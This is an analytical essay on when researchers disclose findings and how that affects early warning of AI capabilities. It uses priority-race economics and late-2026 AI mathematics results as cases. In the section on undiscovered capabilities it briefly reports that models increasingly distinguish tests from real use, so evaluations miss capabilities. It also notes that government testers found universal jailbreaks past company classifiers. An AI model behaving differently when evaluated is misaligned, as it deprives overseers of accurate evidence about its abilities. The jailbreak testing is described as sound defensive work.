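# When researchers disclose their findings, and what that means for early warning of AI capabilities

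## From discovery to spread: the dates that matter for early warning

Early warning of AI capabilities means learning about a new capability before it becomes widespread. Government agencies, rival companies and outside evaluators (organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities) all try to get such warning. We call anyone trying to get it the observer.

Much of what an observer can read comes from the researchers themselves, in papers, company announcements and the test results that accompany a new model. Researchers decide when to release them, and rarely do so on the day they have something to report. A finding (a new result or method, or a newly demonstrated AI capability) exists from the moment a team makes it, even if nobody else hears of it for two years. The warning an observer gets depends on the order and spacing of a few dates, which are easier to follow in an invented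 case.

### Five dates

Suppose an AI company finds a way to train a model to discover security flaws in hospital record software and write working attacks on them without human help. The model first does this on 1 January, the date of discovery. On 1 March, the date of confidential notice, the company describes the result in confidence to a government agency that tests AI models. On 1 June, the date of announcement, it publishes the model's scores but not the training method. A paper describing the method follows on 1 September. By 1 December a second company, in another country, has trained a model that can do the same thing. This is the date of spread, when someone other than the first company has the capability.

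Throughout this period, the original system has been an internal model in the ordinary sense, one that its maker uses in-house and has not released to the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define the term differently, to cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The ordinary sense is more useful for early warning because outsiders can test a released model themselves.

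Between June and September, the hypothetical company's disclosure is partial, because people know that the result exists but not how to reproduce it. Real companies do something similar. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, and reported a large jump in its hacking ability, before releasing it.

### Hidden period and warning time

The hidden period is the time between a finding and its first public disclosure. In the example it lasts five months, from 1 January to 1 June, and the confidential notice in March does not end it. Warning time is the date of spread minus the date the observer learns of the capability, so it depends on the observer's source of information.

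| How the observer learns | Date | Warning time if spread comes on 1 December | Warning time if spread comes on 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | 1 March | 9 months | 1 month |
| Public announcement | 1 June | 6 months | −2 months |
| Published method | 1 September | 3 months | −5 months |

The right-hand column shows the same case, except that another team has independently reached the same result by 1 April and told no one. The agency that heard in March still has a month's warning. A reader of the June announcement is two months late and can't tell, because the announcement looks the same in both cases.

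An observer can therefore calculate warning time only in hindsight. In June, the observer knows when they learned of the capability but can only guess when it will spread. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a rough guide. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the advanced ones tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months. That gap is an average over general ability, and a single dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

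For someone who relies on public announcements, warning time is the interval from discovery to spread minus the hidden period, or eleven months minus five in the example. A longer hidden period reduces the warning only if it delays the spread by less than it delays disclosure. If outsiders can only copy the discovery, and need a fixed time after disclosure to do so, then disclosing six months later also delays the spread by six months, and the warning is unchanged. If outsiders are making the discovery independently, the spread is not delayed, and the warning is six months shorter.

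A capability can be dangerous from the date of its discovery, even if hardly anyone can use it yet, which is a reason to measure early warning from that date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not it is commercially available. It adds that whether a new ability really favours attackers over defenders depends on practical obstacles as well as technical potential, so a discovery may not lead to actual danger.

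Outsiders can seldom measure a hidden period, because the date of discovery is private. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of large biological molecules, is a partial exception. Journals in that field require scientists to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, and the archive keeps the data confidential until release. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) puts the usual gap between deposit and release at two to six months. The full hidden period is longer, since scientists typically deposit a structure only after submitting the manuscript.

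The evidence for AI is less precise. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. Those months are an imperfect measure of how long capabilities go undisclosed, because a company may announce a capability well before it releases the model, or release the model without mentioning some of its abilities.

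### When the dates change places

A leak can change the January-to-December sequence by putting the public announcement ahead of any confidential notice, so the government agency learns of the discovery when everyone else does. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants named insiders leaking milestones as one of the pressures that spread AI capabilities, along with the commercial incentive to sell them and a culture of boasting.

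Theft is worse for the observer, because a thief has no reason to announce anything. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it immediately without learning how the company trained it, so the capability may spread within days of its discovery even while the method stays secret for years. Lesser breaches have already happened. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models.

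Independent rediscovery, in which another team makes the same finding without access to the first team's work, can make a finding spread earlier, during the hidden period. Hill and Stein searched the Protein Data Bank for cases where two or more teams had deposited the same structure before any competitor's version came out. They found 1,611 such cases between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. Their count covers only teams that finished at nearly the same time, so it leaves out rivals who were a year behind but on course to finish. It also comes from a field where each question has one right answer and everyone can see which questions are open. The figure does not carry over to AI, but the cases show that two teams can hold the same undisclosed finding without knowing about each other.

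A model can have a capability before anyone discovers it. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, point out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations can miss capabilities. If a customer is the first to notice a capability, people outside the company had access to it before the developer knew it existed.

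When a company releases a model's weights openly, the public may learn of a new capability on the same day that anyone with suitable computers acquires it. In that case, an observer who depends on public sources gets no warning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, though they can open a proprietary model later.

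### What observers want the time for

In a memo for US policymakers, Kraprayoon and colleagues divide the people involved in early warning into finders, who first identify a dangerous capability; coordinators, who collect the reports and pass them on; and defenders, who can act. Warning time matters because it gives defenders a chance to act. The memo's examples include restricting access to the model, putting the new capability to defensive use, and tightening export controls on particular items.

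In the hospital example, the most urgent job is for the suppliers of the record software to find the flaws, write patches and get hospitals to install them. The quickest way to find the flaws may be to use the model that can exploit them. AI Frontiers calls the months between internal discovery and public release an "adaptation buffer" and proposes that companies give cyber defenders access to the model during that time. This differs from uncontrolled spread because the company can still withdraw access.

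Observers also use the time to test defences. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, which screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers. If the testers had had to wait for the public versions, they would have been looking for the same weaknesses at the same time as attackers.

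Preparing policy takes longer, and it is difficult partly because governments may lack proof. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Warning time eases the dilemma a little because officials can gather evidence about a capability while few people have it.

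How many months are enough depends on the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, threats and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI systems. In other fields, countermeasures depend more on physical work that AI is less able to speed up. Nine months might be more than enough to fix a program but far too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine. Even in software, people may cause the delay, for example if hospitals put off installing the fix.

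### Why researchers disclose at all

Academic scientists disclose their findings mainly because of the priority rule, which gives credit for a finding to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in 1957. Scientists usually cannot sell a basic discovery, and once it is public they cannot stop others from using it. All they can own is the recognition that it was theirs. In a passage that Hill and Stein quote at the start of their article, Merton wrote that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one". To get that recognition, a scientist has to make the finding public.

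Scientists get credit based on when they disclose a result rather than when they discover it, so they have a reason to disclose soon, especially when a rival is close. Disputes over who came first have a long history, including Newton and Leibniz over calculus and Darwin and Wallace over natural selection. But scientists also have a reason to keep a result secret until it is published, because a rival who hears about it while it is only half written up could easily publish first. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, 80 percent rarely or never circulated their findings before a journal published them.

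Profit can give a company a reason to keep a finding secret. The company can earn money from the finding without telling anyone how it works, and may earn more if competitors do not know it exists. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer that describes its internal models could reveal its research strategy, its working methods, or that it has begun training a new system long before release. A model that speeds up AI research is especially valuable to keep internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. But a company that wants customers has to tell them what its product can do, so profit also gives it a reason to disclose.

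Security is a third motive. A full account of the hospital attack method would help attackers at least as much as hospitals, so a responsible team might tell only the agency. According to Kraprayoon and colleagues, people often share such findings too widely or too narrowly. An independent researcher may post the details of a dangerous hacking capability online, or a company may fail to alert the authorities because it fears for its trade secrets or expects trouble with regulators. A company's stated concern for security can be hard to distinguish from a commercial interest in silence, since both lead it to withhold the same paper.

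### A sample chosen by the people under observation

These motives create the main difficulty in monitoring publications, which is that the people being monitored choose what to publish. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a released system produces evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, through user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and competitors' attention. An internal system produces none of this, and information about it gets out "only when companies choose to disclose". They contrast this with US nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Official reporting schemes for AI have begun to require some confidential disclosure, though much of what officials receive is still the company's own summary.

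The company itself may not fully know what its internal systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns about the capabilities of released systems at or shortly after release, and that it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems the same way.

Companies choose which findings to publish, and the delay before publication varies. An observer therefore can't treat the published findings as a representative sample, or work out when each was made by subtracting a fixed number of months. A harmless result that brings its authors credit may appear within weeks, while a method that gives the company a lead over its rivals, or that attackers could use, may stay inside the company for much longer. The published record is therefore likely to be most out of date on the capabilities for which an observer most needs warning.

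## Racing for priority: how rivals bring disclosure forward

A team that delays publishing a new finding usually gains something, such as time to repeat the experiment, close a gap in the proof or write a clearer paper. But another team may publish the same result first and take most of the credit, which scientists call getting scooped. Economists have modelled how long a team should wait given this trade-off. The wait they calculate is roughly the hidden period, so their models help explain why some findings become public much sooner than others.

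### Waiting improves the work and raises the risk

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Mariotti, Bobtcheff and Bolte, 2015) describes a race for priority in which researchers have breakthroughs privately and decide how long to let their ideas mature before disclosing them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) uses a similar model and tests it with structural biology data from the Protein Data Bank.

A simplified, hypothetical case shows the trade-off between improving a paper and publishing it first. A team has a breakthrough at month zero and publishes after m months. The paper's quality, as a share of the best it could be, is 1 − exp(−m/τ), where τ (tau) is measured in months and is larger when the work improves more slowly. With τ at 6, the paper reaches 63 percent of its potential after six months and 86 percent after twelve. A rival working on the same problem publishes at a rate of h a month,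 so the chance that the rival has not yet published after m months is exp(−hm). Only the first team to publish earns anything.

The team's expected reward is the chance of still being first multiplied by the paper's quality, or exp(−hm) × (1 − exp(−m/τ)). The reward peaks when a little more work would raise quality by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of being first. The best wait is therefore m = τ·ln(1 + 1/(hτ)), when quality is 1/(1 + hτ). The table shows the results for a weak and a strong rival, with τ = 6.

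| Rival's monthly rate (h) | Best wait | Quality at publication | Chance the rival publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.8 months | 77% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 months | 45% | 52% |

Against the stronger rival, the team cuts its wait by more than half, publishes a much weaker paper and still loses slightly more often than it wins. Waiting the full 8.8 months would be worse, because the team would then have only a 17 percent chance of coming first.

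The size of the reward does not appear in the formula because doubling it doubles the payoff from every possible publication date, which leaves the best date unchanged. In this simplified case, an important finding comes out sooner than a minor one only if more people are trying to find it.

### What the full models add

In the simplified case, the rival publishes at a fixed rate, whatever the team does. In the model of Mariotti and colleagues, the rival faces the same choice as the team, so each researcher hurries partly because the other is hurrying. They show that the race between two equally able researchers has a unique equilibrium, meaning there is only one pair of strategies where neither researcher would gain by changing strategy alone. A differential equation describes how long each waits.

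They also find that getting better at discovering ideas and getting better at developing them have opposite effects on quality. The simplified case suggests why. When the strong rival publishes at a rate of 0.2 a month, the team's best wait gives a quality of 45 percent. If the rival gets better at finding breakthroughs and its rate doubles to 0.4, the team's best wait falls to 2.1 months and quality falls to 29 percent. If instead the team develops its ideas twice as fast, so that τ is 3 months, it waits 2.9 months and quality rises to about 62 percent. If both changes happen together, quality stays at 45 percent and the wait is 1.8 months, half the original. A technology that sped up discovery and development equally would therefore shorten hidden periods without making the published work worse.

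Mariotti and colleagues find that when two rival researchers differ in ability, the more efficient one always lets ideas mature for longer than the less efficient one. The strongest team in a race may therefore have held its result longest, which matters to an observer trying to guess how old a new result is. Mariotti and colleagues also find that maturation is worth more to researchers closer to the technological frontier, which offsets part of the pressure to rush.

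Hill and Stein also model the decision to enter the race. A scientist with an idea must first invest in starting the project, for example by writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a protein crystal, and investing more raises the chance of success. Scientists invest more in projects they can see have high potential, such as a protein that matters for drug development. More scientists therefore succeed in starting these projects, which raises the risk of being scooped and leads everyone involved to publish sooner. The model's main prediction is that scientists carry out the most important projects worst.

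In their model, the scientists also can't observe each other's progress, so neither gives up on seeing that the other is ahead, and both keep racing until one publishes. If teams in a field announced their progress, there might be fewer close finishes, because those far behind would have reason to switch to something else.

### The price of coming second

In the simplified case, the loser gets nothing, and how hard a team should race depends on whether that is true. The loser's share is hard to measure because beaten teams often abandon their projects, which then never appear in the published literature. The Protein Data Bank solves this problem because scientists deposit their structures there before publication, so it includes projects that lost at the last moment even if no journal published them.

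In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein used these deposits to compare winners and losers in the 1,611 races described earlier, counting the first team to release as the winner. Both teams had already finished, so the loser would have had the priority paper if the winner had not existed, and it had little opportunity to change its work in response. Comparing the two papers therefore comes close to isolating the reward for being first. The comparison would mislead if better laboratories usually won, but the outcomes were highly unpredictable, and little-known teams beat prestigious ones as well as the reverse. They also controlled for the teams' observable characteristics.

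Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the papers that beat them, or 44 percent of the pair's combined total. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared. Among papers in the same journal, it shrank to 4 percent.

Reputation also affects how readers divide the credit. A well-known laboratory that scooped a relatively unknown one received 65 percent of the citations, while an unknown laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten. The scooped researchers' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer if they were novices.

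Scientists believe the penalty for being scooped is much harsher than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that a competitor had published first, and on average the biologists expected 59 percent fewer citations than the competitor. The biologists also estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the rate in the archive is about 3 percent.

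The simplified case can show how much such pessimism matters. In this version, τ is still 6 and the rival's rate is still 0.2, but a scooped team keeps part of its reward and publishes on its planned date anyway. The reward also loses 5 percent of its value with each month of delay, for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as a grant running out. The best wait then depends on how much the team expects to lose by coming second.

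| Expected loss from coming second | Best wait | Quality at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 months | 77% |
| 21% (the measured citation penalty) | 8.0 months | 73% |
| 59% (the penalty scientists expect) | 5.3 months | 59% |
| Everything | 3.1 months | 40% |

A team that knew the measured penalty would bring disclosure forward by less than a month. Most of the rush in this example comes from the mistaken belief, so a field can have short hidden periods just because its members think the competition is fierce.

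The fear may be less irrational than the survey suggests, because the 21 percent applies only to teams that had finished when the rival's paper came out. Hill and Stein also found that teams scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. The penalty for being scooped grew as they waited, but many partly made up for it by using the time to add further structures or analyse what the protein does. So although a race brings the first disclosure forward, it can delay the loser's by more than a year. The loser's paper may also contain findings that the winner never made.

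### Do races cause the lower quality?

To test the prediction that scientists rush the most important projects, Hill and Stein needed to measure how promising a project looked before anyone had worked on it. They used characteristics that a scientist could see in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the protein's structure would eventually receive. They measured quality with standard scores for how well a structure fits the experimental data, which reflect how carefully a team did the work, not how interesting the protein is.

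They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be in a priority race. Teams finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Controlling for protein complexity barely changed the estimates. This matters because important proteins might be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of their structures even without competition. A second check used human proteins, which attract much more competition than proteins from other organisms but are slightly less complex on average. Their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

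The most persuasive test uses scientists who have less reason to race. Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of protein structures for others to build on. Only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with over 80 percent of everyone else's. If structures of high-potential proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to work with, quality should fall with potential as steeply for these groups as for ordinary laboratories. It fell more steeply for ordinary laboratories, as one would expect if competition caused some of the decline.

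The test is limited because the two kinds of scientist differ in more than how much they want credit. Structural genomics groups choose targets for a different purpose, and they might pick the more tractable of the important proteins or use equipment better suited to them. The difference in slopes would then partly reflect those choices. They are a weaker explanation for why high-potential structures also took less time, since difficult proteins should take longer.

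Later teams recover most of the lost quality by solving the same structure again. Improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs around $100,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.9 billion and $5.5 billion on such improvements since the archive opened in 1971.

### How far one field generalises

The features that make structural biology convenient to study also make it unusual. Each protein has one correct structure, so two papers about it are close substitutes and the second adds little. Hill and Stein suggest that the penalty for publishing second may therefore be higher than in economics, where two papers on the same question can differ a great deal. But repeating an experiment has some value as confirmation, which a second proof of the same theorem may lack, so the penalty could be larger in pure mathematics. Hill and Stein expect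 their qualitative conclusions to hold in similar areas of the life sciences and are more cautious about other fields.

The direction of the effect should carry over to AI research more easily than the numbers. Teams that want credit and fear that a rival is close have a reason to publish sooner. But AI research often lacks a shared list of questions with a single right answer. Two companies that improve a model's reasoning may use different methods and describe the improvement differently, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had made the same finding. Mathematics is the exception, because a famous open problem is as well defined as a protein, and in late 2026 AI companies were solving such problems simultaneously.

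### Three mathematical results from late 2026

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, which was still the evening of the 26th in California.

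Anthropic also gave a discovery date of 16 October, when an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic therefore held the finding for ten or eleven days before disclosing it. OpenAI's date, 26 October, is when it announced its proof, so the dates don't show which company found its proof first.

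The statement accompanying Anthropic's paper mentions that OpenAI had independently reached a similar result, so Anthropic knew about its rival when it posted. It may have published that evening because OpenAI had just done so, or the paper may have been ready anyway. A company that publishes second has a good reason to reveal when it made its discovery, since an earlier date is evidence that it did not copy. That date helps observers measure the hidden period between discovery and disclosure. But the same motive could lead the company to claim too early a date, so observers have reason to check it against any other records.

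OpenAI's announcement of 26 October also included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's model had found the proof eight days earlier, on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, followed on 19 October. No rival is known to have been close to publishing a proof, so the short delay is hard to attribute to a race over this problem.

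The third case came a month later and concerned the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. His standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square table of numbers that differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the conjecture implies that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

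Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture and posted their proofs on GitHub. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's proof went up at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November and OpenAI's at 09:30, three hours and 47 minutes later. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) also puts the gap at about four hours. A Czech report by miho, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, dates both proofs to 23 November, which matches the Beijing times when converted to California time.

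| Result | Company | Found | Published (UTC where a time is known) | Hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | OpenAI | – | 26 October | – |
| 3-SAT | Anthropic | 16 October | 27 October, 05:12 | 10–11 days |
| Local smoothing | OpenAI | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic | – | 23 November, 21:43 (reported) | – |
| VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI | – | 24 November, 01:30 (reported) | – |

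The two releases came four hours apart, but the gap between the discoveries may be very different. 新智元 put OpenAI's formal proof at 440,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI is unlikely to have written all of that after seeing Anthropic's paper, given that its much-publicised local smoothing proof was not formalised in Lean until the next day. It very probably had the result already, and either planned to publish that day or brought the release forward when Anthropic's appeared. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in several key steps, which also suggests that the companies worked separately. It remains unclear how long each company had held its proof.

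Even the known hidden periods are extremely short by the standards of structural biology, and rivalry may not be the main reason. AI has also made it much faster to turn an idea into a checked proof, which corresponds to a smaller τ in the simplified case. If τ were three days and a rival published at a rate of 0.2 a month, the best wait would be about twelve days, and the work would then be 98 percent complete. At the same rival rate, the best wait was 3.6 months when τ was six months.

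### How finished the proofs were

The figure of 98 percent is too high if a proof counts as finished only when people understand it. A computer can confirm the steps of a proof within days, but mathematicians may need much longer to see why it works and how it relates to what they already knew. The companies published after computers had checked the proofs but before mathematicians had done most of this work. On Hexagon, the online archive where Anthropic posted its 3-SAT paper, the entry is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. When the VP versus VNP proofs came out, no mathematician had yet read all of Anthropic's, according to 张.

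Outsiders soon began supplying details missing from OpenAI's paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate something it did not give, the input size at which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm starts to do better than trying every possibility. For the version that achieves the paper's main bound, this takes at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result still overturns the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, but it currently has no practical use. Szeider also found that the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean was correct but covered a weaker bound than the one in the paper.

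These gaps look like the effects of rushing that Hill and Stein measured. To attribute them to a race, though, we would need to know how finished the companies' work is when nobody else is about to publish. The structural genomics groups provide that comparison in the Protein Data Bank study. The closest equivalent here is OpenAI's large release of 6 October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad collection of results from an internal model, after OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release them. OpenAI may have had rivals on some of the problems, but no particular competitor seems to have determined the timing.

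That release was also unfinished in places. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42 percent of which had a complete Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though the paper notes that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. The two October 3-SAT papers and both VP versus VNP proofs came with formal versions, so on that measure the races produced more finished work than the bulk release did. The problems in those races were also far more famous, which would have justified extra checking. On this evidence, racing is at most part of why AI companies publish proofs before people have digested them. Models now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, which would leave a backlog even if only one company were doing the work.

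A company can also claim a result before it shows any proof. OpenAI did this with an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company announced the result on a press call before any outsider had seen the argument, and that the version it later published narrowed the claim. An early announcement lets a team claim priority while it keeps working. Observers learn of the result sooner, but the description they get of it is less reliable.

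### What an observer gains from a race

An observer who read the companies' repositories every day would have learned of the 3-SAT and local smoothing results within two weeks of their discovery. The published record is nearly up to date for findings of this kind. But the short delay does not guarantee much warning, because the rival may already have the same finding.

The gap between discovery and publication also understates how long the capability stayed hidden. Anthropic's internal model found its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, but the model must have existed before then, and it may have been capable of work at that level for some time before anyone gave it the problem. There may be no clear date when it became able to prove theorems of this kind. Anyone trying to work out when a company's models became this capable therefore needs to look at earlier results too, including failed attempts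 if the company discloses them.

Faster disclosure makes reports less reliable. The claim in the first report of the Navier–Stokes result was broader than the proof supported, and a count of solved problems made on 6 October would have needed revision that week. Such errors do little harm in mathematics, and a formal proof lets outsiders catch many of them quickly. An early report about a model's ability to design a pathogen would be harder to check, because the test might require laboratory work that few people are allowed to do.

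The larger limitation is that researchers race to publish only when they benefit from publishing. A proof of a famous theorem brings a company prestige and shows customers what its model can do, and the company can publish the whole proof without explaining how it trained the model. But the company has a financial incentive to keep a better training method secret, and a close rival may even strengthen that incentive, because a paper might supply the one step the rival lacks.

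Structural genomics shows a milder version of the same problem. Groups in this field put their structures in a public archive because that is their job, but about four in five of those structures would be missed by an observer who read only journals. Even scientists who want credit may keep quiet about an intermediate result if publishing it would earn them some recognition but also help a rival reach a larger prize first.

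## Holding results back: when delay pays

By the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser would operate but had not built one. They published the idea and filed for a patent. Gordon Gould applied for a similar patent the following March, and the patent office refused him because Schawlow and Townes had applied first. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories to build the device, and showed their competitors how it would work. Theodore Maiman won in May 1960.

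In *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, Boyer (2013) uses the invention of the laser to ask when scientists should publish an intermediate result, which earns some credit itself and is a step towards a larger finding. If Schawlow and Townes had held back their result, they might have built the first laser, but Gould would have got the patent.

Strategic delay is holding back a publishable finding because the holder gains more by waiting. The holder may want a head start on a larger prize, as in the laser case, or may be earning money from the finding while nobody else has it. Either way, the holder loses something if publication helps a rival.

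### A model of the choice

Suppose a team has an intermediate result that would earn it credit a. The final result is worth V to whoever reaches it first. The team would reach the final result at a rate of s a month, and a rival who knew the intermediate result would do so at a rate of r. The rival doesn't yet know the intermediate result, but finds it independently at a rate of μ (mu) a month and publishes it at once. A rate of 0.1 a month means an average wait of ten months. If two events can happen at rates s and r, the one with rate s comes first with probability s/(s + r).

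If the holder publishes now, it collects a and then races the rival on equal terms for V. Publishing is therefore worth:

a + V·s/(s + r)

If the holder hides the result, one of two things ends the wait. With probability s/(s + μ) the holder reaches the final result first, publishes everything and collects a + V. With probability μ/(s + μ) the rival finds the intermediate result first and publishes it. The holder then loses a but can still race for V, a chance worth V·s/(s + r). Hiding is therefore worth:

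[s·(a + V) + μ·V·s/(s + r)] / (s + μ)

To compare the two, subtract the value of publishing from the value of hiding and multiply by (s + μ). The terms containing a come to s·a − (s + μ)·a, which is −a·μ. The terms containing V come to s·V − s·V·s/(s + r), which is V·s·r/(s + r). Hiding therefore pays when:

V·s·r/(s + r) > a·μ

The left side is the monthly gain from secrecy. The holder finishes at rate s, and finishing alone wins a prize that an informed rival would have taken with probability r/(s + r). The right side is the monthly risk of losing credit for the intermediate result.

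With a = 1, V = 6 and all three rates at 0.1 a month, publishing is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Hiding is worth 7 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 5, so the team does better by hiding.

If a rival is good at finding the intermediate result (a high μ), the holder should publish before it loses the credit, but if the rival is good at exploiting that result (a high r), the holder should hide it. A small laboratory with an original idea and a much larger competitor may have the most to lose by publishing.

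### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, a reward next year is worth as much as the same reward today. If rewards instead lose value at a rate of δ (delta) a month, hiding is better than publishing only when V·s·r/(s + r + δ) is greater than a·(μ + δ). In the example, the holder should switch to publishing once δ exceeds 0.1, roughly 10 percent a month. Ordinary interest rates are far too low to change this decision, but a researcher whose contract is about to end might discount future rewards that steeply.

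Adding rivals has a larger effect. If every team works at the same rate, the holder gains by hiding the intermediate result only when the final result is worth more than the intermediate one times the number of teams, including the holder. If the final result's value, V, is six times the intermediate result's value, a, the holder does equally well either way with six teams and should publish with seven. A field with many teams can therefore be more open than one with two, even though every team is selfish.

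The rival may also hide what it finds. The holder then risks less by waiting, because it doesn't lose the credit as soon as the rival makes the same discovery. One team's secrecy can therefore encourage the other's. In the example, hiding becomes worth 5.25 instead of 5, and the average hidden period rises from five months to seven and a half.

A finding can also earn money while it stays secret, for example by making a company's product cheaper to run. If that income is u a month and stops on disclosure, the left side of the condition increases by u. A holder who expects no larger prize should hide the finding whenever u exceeds a·μ. If no rival is likely to find the result, even a small income is enough to justify hiding it.

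Finally, the model assumes that publication gives the rival everything and brings the holder nothing except credit. In practice, some of the holder's know-how never gets into the paper, which lowers r. The holder may also receive useful comments or offers of help, which matter more once its own progress slows. Both effects make publishing more attractive than the formula implies.

### Does the desire for credit make scientists share?

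In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through a series of steps, each with chance p of passing a step in each period. He compares publishing every step immediately with publishing nothing until the end. If all the steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, publishing immediately is better even for a scientist who cares only about personal reward.

Scientists can gain from secrecy when the steps differ in reward or difficulty. With two steps, Boyer finds that a scientist should hide the intermediate result if the final one is worth more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much, which is close to twice as much when research is hard and p is small. If the rewards are equal, the scientist should hide the intermediate result when the second step is more than about twice as likely to succeed as the first. The two-stage model above gives the same thresholds of two when both teams work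 at the same rates.

Boyer also conjectures that in a long chain of uneven steps, scientists would bundle small results with the larger ones that follow and publish each bundle when it is complete. Outsiders would then see fewer and larger advances than the laboratory had made.

*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) extends the argument to any number of scientists and stages, and to scientists who differ in ability. "Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community. Heesen shows that if each stage earns at least as much credit per month of expected work as any later stage, the only equilibrium is for everyone to share immediately. Scientists who are not perfectly rational, but who occasionally try a different strategy and keep it if it earns them more, also end up sharing nearly all the time.

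This condition is stricter than necessary. Heesen cites a more general one, which Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2014. For two teams, it is the inequality derived above with the sign reversed. But Banerjee and colleagues did not show that sharing is the only equilibrium under it.

One of Heesen's own examples shows how sharing breaks down. Two equally fast scientists face two stages worth 16 units of credit each, and they can complete the final stage three times as quickly as the intermediate one. If both share, each expects 16. A scientist who hides while the other shares expects 17 and leaves the other with 15, so both hide. Each then expects 16, the same as if both had shared, but everyone else must wait longer for the result.

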